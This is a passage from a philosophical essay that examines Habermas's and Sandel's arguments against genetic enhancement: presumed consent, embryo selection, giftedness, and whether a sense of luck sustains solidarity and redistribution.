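Habermas accepted therapy, even on embryos, but thought that we may presume a future person's consent only to the prevention of extreme evils that practically everyone would reject. A doctor who corrects a severe genetic disease can presume this consent, and so treats the embryo as someone who will one day be able to confirm or reject that presumption. Parents who want a cleverer child, by contrast, are consulting only their own preferences.

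In practice he allowed a little more than this. He thought a stronger immune system and a longer life were consistent with the aims of medicine, although both would improve a healthy person. He would probably also have accepted the aim of He Jiankui's attempt to make twins resistant to HIV.

Birnbacher saw no plausible reason for anyone to refuse a better memory, which suggests that parents could presume a child's consent to it as they could to a stronger immune system. Habermas answered that parents cannot know whether such a trait will benefit their child. A person who cannot forget may suffer for it, and a very intelligent child may attract envy or become ceaselessly ambitious. He wrote that even a mild physical handicap might prove to be an advantage. Pugh replies that parents never have certainty and that a likely benefit is reason enough to act. They read bedtime stories, for example,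 because a story is more likely to help a child learn to read than to make her melancholy. I think Pugh's argument is stronger, because Habermas's doubts would also count against treating some mild conditions.

Presumed consent is also hard to reconcile with the argument from birth. Pugh points out that therapy, like enhancement, replaces chance with someone's decision. If a cured child can still see herself as the author of her life, then authorship does not require an untouched genome and depends instead on the presumed consent.

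### Violin lessons at three

Suppose parents could edit an embryo for musical talent. One couple does this, while another starts their daughter on the violin at three and makes her practice every day. Both daughters later want to become carpenters. Neither can undo what her parents did, but both can choose not to play the violin.

In his postscript, Habermas discussed nearly the same case, a gifted child whose parents drill her in tennis or music when she is too young to accept or refuse. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the results might be hard to tell apart from those of genetic design. But he replied that if the training is irreversible and shapes the course of her particular life, it is open to the same criticism, and nobody can use it to excuse genetic design.

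The reply is logically fair, but it weakens his position considerably. He had started from a sharp difference between genes and upbringing, and now had to treat some upbringing as the same kind of offense as genetic design. Most people would say that pushy parents can be unkind or foolish, but not that they threaten a child's standing as an equal.

Some difference remains between choosing a child's genes and choosing its lessons. A three-year-old who hates the violin can cry, and decent parents will notice and perhaps stop, but an embryo cannot signal that its parents are making a mistake. This is a reason to be more cautious with genes than with lessons, though not obviously a reason to prohibit genetic choices.

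Musical talent is one of the easier cases for parents to defend, because a person can ignore a talent. Habermas thought that people identify with abilities more easily than with dispositions such as docility or aggressiveness. His argument seems strongest against parents who edit an embryo to be docile, because they would be interfering with the child's ability to say no, and she might never complain about it.

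### Choosing an embryo instead of changing it

The claim about authorship faces a further difficulty with embryo selection, which companies now sell. Suppose a couple has five embryos and implants the one with the highest score for IQ. Their daughter later resents having been chosen for her intelligence. But if her parents had ignored the scores, they would probably have implanted a different embryo, and she would not exist. Unless her life is not worth living, it is hard to say that the choice harmed her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

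Ronald Dworkin argued to Habermas that a boy whose parents selected for a boy can hardly complain that he would rather have been a girl, because the girl would have been somebody else. Habermas accepted this but replied that other people can criticize a genetic decision even when the person it produced is in no position to. If parents choose one of five embryos, critics can object to the parents' attitude. But they cannot say that the parents took away freedom the child would otherwise have had, because chance put together each genome and the parents only picked one.

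Habermas's other objections to embryo selection do not depend on harm to the child who is born. He disliked parents creating embryos on condition that they pass a test, and he feared that this would accustom people to designing children. Even when the disease was terrible, he was unsure whether selection could count as therapy, because the rejected embryo never becomes a person who could confirm the consent presumed on its behalf. He would have accepted correcting such diseases, if that became safe, more readily than discarding the embryo. American policy currently allows selection but blocks the editing of embryos for pregnancy, which is the reverse of his preference.

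So his objection still applies to couples who rank their embryos, but mainly as a criticism of their attitude. A selected daughter may well feel pressure from her parents' hopes, but she learns of those hopes through what her parents say and do, and she can respond to them.

### "So what?"

Habermas himself raised the most damaging possibility, which was that designed people might get used to the idea and shrug it off by saying "so what?" People had already absorbed the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin that they were not at the center of things. He also thought it rather unlikely that designed people would lose the ordinary sense of living in their own bodies. He had no real answer, and in the postscript he mostly wrote about what a designed person "may" feel or "risks" losing. Thomas Nagel, among others, found it implausible that she would feel this at all.

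If most designed people would not mind having been designed, the argument applies only to the minority who would. Pugh acknowledges that even if future technology lets these people reverse an enhancement, they might first endure years of distress, and that a teenager might not dare tell parents who had spent a fortune on her that she minded. He still doubts that a small risk of such cases rules out every enhancement, and that seems right for traits that almost anyone would welcome.

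Schäfer (2019), in *An ambiguity in Habermas's argument against liberal eugenics*, distinguishes a threat to people whose parents modified them from a threat to everyone that arises merely because genes have become controllable. In the postscript, Habermas says that once parents can choose, any person can blame her genome on something they did or failed to do. A daughter with no ear for music could ask her parents why they left her without one. On this version of the argument, parents cannot protect a child by leaving her genes alone, and a ban would only transfer the blame to the legislature, so it is hard to see what policy would satisfy Habermas once the technology exists.

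Sandel also argued that a concern for autonomy cannot explain why people also feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. Habermas would not have counted this as a fault, because his argument did not apply to such adults. He compared an adult who chose to alter her own genes to someone having cosmetic surgery. Sandel shared the unease, so he needed an objection that did not depend on what enhancement does to a child's freedom.

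## Talent as a gift and what the fortunate owe

Sandel objected to the attitude of the people who do the enhancing. He thought the wish to control one's own talents, or a child's, was a mistake even if it left everyone free. He and the Council both thought it would still be a mistake if enhancement were cheap, so they treated the genetic upper class that Fukuyama feared as a secondary problem.

### Why unequal access came second

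In his essay for The Atlantic, Sandel considered the danger that rich families would pass on enhancements until humanity divided into two subspecies. He asked whether this is troubling because the poor would miss the benefits or because the rich would "somehow be dehumanized". He thought worrying about access distracts people from asking whether enhancement is worth wanting at all. If height treatments were unfair to the poor, the government could subsidize them and tax buyers to compensate everyone left relatively shorter. But parents would still feel they had to pay for injections for healthy children.

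The President's Council on Bioethics made the same point with a joke. Although it had just warned of a biotechnological aristocracy, it compared people who demand equal access to a diner who complains, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" It added that "even an elite can be dehumanized" and that few people would want to live under the rigid caste system of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, even in the top caste.

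The joke about contaminated food works only if enhancement really is harmful. If a better memory is good for the child who gets it, access to it matters a lot. Even a harmful enhancement can give its users an advantage over everyone else, as steroids can damage an athlete's heart and still help him win. Many readers have found Sandel too relaxed about this. Pomona College's *Sandel against enhancement*, a set of notes from a 2007 course, records that most of the class thought equality much more important than he did. Streiffer's *Human Enhancement* (2010), a review of a collection that includes Sandel's essay, calls Sandel's remark about subsidies naive. *Enhancing the collectivist critique* (2021) adds that Sandel assumes a free market in enhancement, and that some of the harms he fears depend on that assumption.

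### Giftedness and the drive to mastery

Many people dislike steroids because the athlete seems to do less of the work himself. Sandel saw some truth in this but thought the greater danger was too much agency, which he called hyperagency. He argued that people who enhance themselves or their children lose sight of giftedness, which for him included the idea that not everything in the world is ours to use as we like.

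Sandel's best illustration comes from sport. Baseball fans admire Pete Rose, who became a great player through effort, but they also admire Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look easy. Nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. Sandel concluded that sport partly honors natural gifts, and that athletes who engineer their muscles treat even those gifts as something to achieve by willpower.

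Sandel thought parents learn the same lesson. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they have to take the children who arrive. He borrowed a phrase for the right attitude, "openness to the unbidden", from the theologian William F. May's remarks to the Council. Sandel thought parents should still treat a child's illnesses and help her develop her talents, but that parents bent on making a champion of their child share the fault of parents who would design one. He could therefore accept the comparison between genes and lessons that had embarrassed Habermas, and criticize both.

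Sandel had also applied the idea to animals in his 2002 paper for the Council. He imagined engineers altering the gene that makes hens want to roam, so that the birds no longer minded small cages. The hens would suffer less, but many people would still feel that something was wrong. Sandel thought this unease must come from a sense that life is not ours to master without limit.

The philosopher Frances Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, asked whether a desire for mastery could make enhancement wrong. As Kurtulmuş (2018) explains in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, Kamm argued that people who want mastery as a means to something else, such as a child's happiness, already value something beyond their own will. People who want mastery for its own sake, but also want other things, can still welcome good things that come without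 their efforts. She also argued that we may not admire a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely to master nature, but he is surely allowed to do it. Streiffer called Kamm's reply to Sandel "absolutely devastating".

Sandel answered in his book that he was concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being", not with individual motives. He argued that this habit could weaken parents' unconditional love or the willingness of fortunate people to share. Hauskeller (2011) defends him similarly in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, arguing that Sandel considers enhancement unwise rather than immoral. This defense answers the example of the scientist, but it also turns the argument into a prediction about how enhancement would affect a culture, for which Sandel gave little evidence.

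His second reply is more interesting. He wrote that people who alter their own nature are changing themselves to fit the world when they could be changing the world, and he called this "the deepest form of disempowerment". This explains the hens better than his earlier account did, since the farmer could have given them more room. It also applies to short boys who get hormone injections because other people think less of them. It applies less well to a researcher who takes a drug to improve her memory, because she may use her better memory to change the world.

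### Which gifts to keep

The Council accepted the idea of giftedness but found it incomplete. Nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and cancer, so people cannot decide what to keep and what to fight just by respecting what nature gives. The Council concluded that the given can guide us only if something in human nature is good as well as given. It suggested natural procreation, the human life cycle and erotic longing, but in its closing chapter it did not argue that this condition is met. Its argument began with humility toward nature but ended up needing a theory of human nature, as Fukuyama's did.

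Hauskeller distinguished the given from the gifted. Anything can be given, but a gift must be good, or at least seem good to the person who has it. It is also undeserved, and the recipient ought to take care of it. Smallpox is given, but it is not a gift because it is not good. However, somebody must decide which parts of human nature are good before calling them gifts, and the word "gift" does not help with that decision. A useful gene that parents paid a clinic to add would also pass these tests. It would be good for the child, who would have done nothing to earn it, and unlike a natural talent, it would have a giver.

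The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected to calling natural talents gifts, because a gift requires a giver and nature offers "no likely suspects". Hauskeller replied that people often feel grateful with nobody to thank, for example for being healthy or still being able to walk. *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that if our talents were gifts from our parents or fellow citizens, these people could permit us to change them. Everyone on earth would lack that authority only if the talents came from God. Even this depends on the religion, because someone who believes in reincarnation may regard her talents as the result of her own past lives.

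Hauskeller seems right that gratitude does not need a giver, but being grateful for something rarely rules out improving it. Someone who inherits a house can be thankful for it and still build an extension. Kahane (2011) likewise concluded in *Mastery Without Mystery* that openness to the unbidden may be valuable but cannot support Sandel's objection to enhancement.

### Humility and responsibility

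Sandel also gave a secular account of what people would lose if they stopped seeing talents as gifts. He thought that humility, responsibility and solidarity would all change.

He called parenthood "a school for humility", because parents care deeply about their children and cannot choose what they will be like. A commenter on Crooked Timber objected that families mostly want to pass their advantages on to their children. Both claims are true of many parents, and parents who can't choose their child's genes still seem able to be very proud of the child.

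Sandel thought enhancement would vastly expand what people are held responsible for. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Some baseball players already criticized teammates who took the field without stimulants, which they called "playing naked". Parents would have to answer for the traits they failed to choose for their children, a worry Habermas also raises in his postscript.

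This burden could be heavy, but a new responsibility is not always a reason to reject the power that created it. Vaccines made parents responsible for having their children vaccinated, yet few would prefer to be without vaccines. *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* (2024) similarly concludes that the idea is striking but hard to turn into an argument against enhancement, because it relies on the mistaken assumption that nobody should expect enhanced people to meet their added responsibilities.

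### Why the successful share

Solidarity is the most political part of Sandel's case, and he added it after his 2002 paper. The argument has four steps:

1. Successful people owe much of their success to talents they did nothing to earn.
2. Knowing this gives them a reason to share with people who have fewer talents.
3. Enhancement would make talents a matter of choice instead of luck.
4. The successful would then think of themselves as self-made, and would see those at the bottom as "simply unfit" instead of unlucky.

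He compared this to insurance. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 10 percent risk of losing $10,000. About 100 of them will lose a total of $1 million, so each of the 1,000 pays a premium of $1,000. Then a genetic test divides them into two equal groups.

| | Risk | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the test | 10% | $1,000 |
| Low-risk half | 2% | $200 |
| High-risk half | 18% | $1,800 |

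If the premium stays at $1,000, each low-risk person pays $800 more than their own risk costs, so a rival insurer can easily tempt them away. The 500 who remain will have about 90 losses between them, so their premium must rise to $1,800. The total cost is still $1 million, but the lucky half no longer helps pay for the unlucky half.

In this example the damage comes from knowledge, not from enhancement. Enhancement might even repair it. If a clinic could reduce everyone's risk to 2 percent, all 1,000 people would pay $200 and could share a pool again. If only the rich could afford the clinic, the pool would stay divided, but the problem would then be access, which Sandel ranked second. Governments can also keep a pool together by law. In 2008 Congress barred American health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, though it left life insurers free to do so.

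Sandel meant insurance only as an analogy, and he admitted that the danger from enhancement was more speculative. But the analogy fails at an important point. People in an insurance pool share because they don't yet know who will be unlucky, and those who knew they would be lucky would have no reason to join. A successful surgeon already knows that she did well in the genetic lottery, and on Sandel's account this is why she should share.

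### Would enhanced people still be lucky?

A simpler problem with the third step is that no child chooses her genes, as Sandel himself pointed out against the argument from autonomy. If a girl's parents buy her a talent for mathematics, she is lucky in her parents and their wealth, and she has at least as much reason as a naturally gifted child to share what she earns. The argument fits adults who enhance themselves better, though they too would need the luck of being able to afford it.

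Chance would also still affect the rest of life. Kurtulmuş points out that two people with equally good genes can fare very differently, and that genes do not fully determine what a person is like. Allen Buchanan likewise doubted that we would ever run short of things we cannot control. Hauskeller replied that what matters is whether people would still appreciate their luck. He is right that Sandel's argument depends on this, because enhanced people might be as lucky as anyone and still refuse to believe it.

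Even if they did refuse, they could have other reasons to help. Doctors treat a reckless driver because he needs treatment, whether or not the crash was bad luck. Levin argued in The New York Sun that if solidarity failed, the underlying cause would be a loss of faith in human equality, which Sandel never explored. People who believe that everyone matters equally can accept a duty to the poor whatever they think about the source of their own talents.

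Kamm answered more practically that if many people improve themselves or others, fewer people will be badly off and need help. Hauskeller objected that solidarity is part of a good life as well as a way of relieving need, and that without it people would be independent and lonely. This objection has some merit, but a person who struggles to read would probably rather read well than receive other people's sympathy.

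Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, considers a healthy man with a rare blood type who may donate blood out of gratitude for his health. But the man might also donate out of empathy or trust, and people can cultivate gratitude deliberately, for instance by keeping a gratitude diary. Danaher therefore suggests giving priority to enhancements that strengthen such feelings. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, a paper in *Social Theory and Practice*, also argues against Sandel that enhancement could increase solidarity. It cites studies in which the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting in economic games, but notes a later study suggesting that the effect extends only to members of one's own group. If that is right, giving oxytocin to an enhanced elite might increase its members' loyalty mainly to one another.

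### Does a belief in luck make people share?

Several recent studies bear on the second step, from luck to sharing. In September 2026 Ingvild Almås and colleagues published *Fairness Across the World*, an international study of why people accept inequality. According to AlphaGalileo, a science news service, whether inequality came from luck or merit mattered much more to people than the cost of redistribution. This supports Sandel, but a summary on TherapyToronto reports that in some countries most people opposed redistributing even wealth gained by chance.

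Pañeda-Fernández, Kamphorst and colleagues (2026), in *The relevance of meritocratic beliefs for redistributive preferences increases with income*, found that belief in merit helps explain why the rich do not support more redistribution, but not why the poor accept inequality. This fits Sandel's argument fairly well, since he worried mainly about what the successful would think.

Two other experiments are harder to reconcile with Sandel's argument. *Misperceiving economic success* (2025), a large survey experiment in the United States, found that economic rewards themselves change people's beliefs about whether success comes from effort or luck, and that successful people prefer not to learn the real reasons for their success. If so, the successful can lose sight of their luck even without enhancement. IZA, a labor economics institute, describes an experiment by Marcel Preuss, Germán Reyes,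 Jason Somerville and Joy Wu in which 2,400 workers did a task and competed in pairs for a prize. Other people, who decided how to divide the winnings, tolerated inequality more when luck had given the workers unequal opportunities than when it had directly determined the winner. Genetic luck usually works through opportunities, because it makes winning easier but the winner still has to do the work. People may therefore already excuse genetic luck more readily than Sandel assumed, whether it is natural or bought.

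Sandel came to think that the sense of giftedness was already failing, even without genetic engineering. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) he argued that successful Americans already believe they deserve their success, and that this belief makes them arrogant and humiliates everyone else. He put much of the blame on competition for places at elite universities, which teaches the winners that they earned their positions. He also extended the argument about luck to the demand for talent. LeBron James did not earn his gift for basketball, and he is also lucky to live in a society that pays for it, unlike Renaissance Florence, which wanted fresco painters.

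This second kind of luck would still matter if people had perfect control over their genes. Someone who designed his own talents would not have created the demand for them, so he could not claim all the credit for what he earned. The later book thus weakens the argument of the earlier one. It also proposes a remedy that does not involve biotechnology and would work just as well if some people had edited genes. Sandel suggested that selective universities reject applicants who could not do the work and choose among the rest by lottery, so that those admitted would know they had been lucky.
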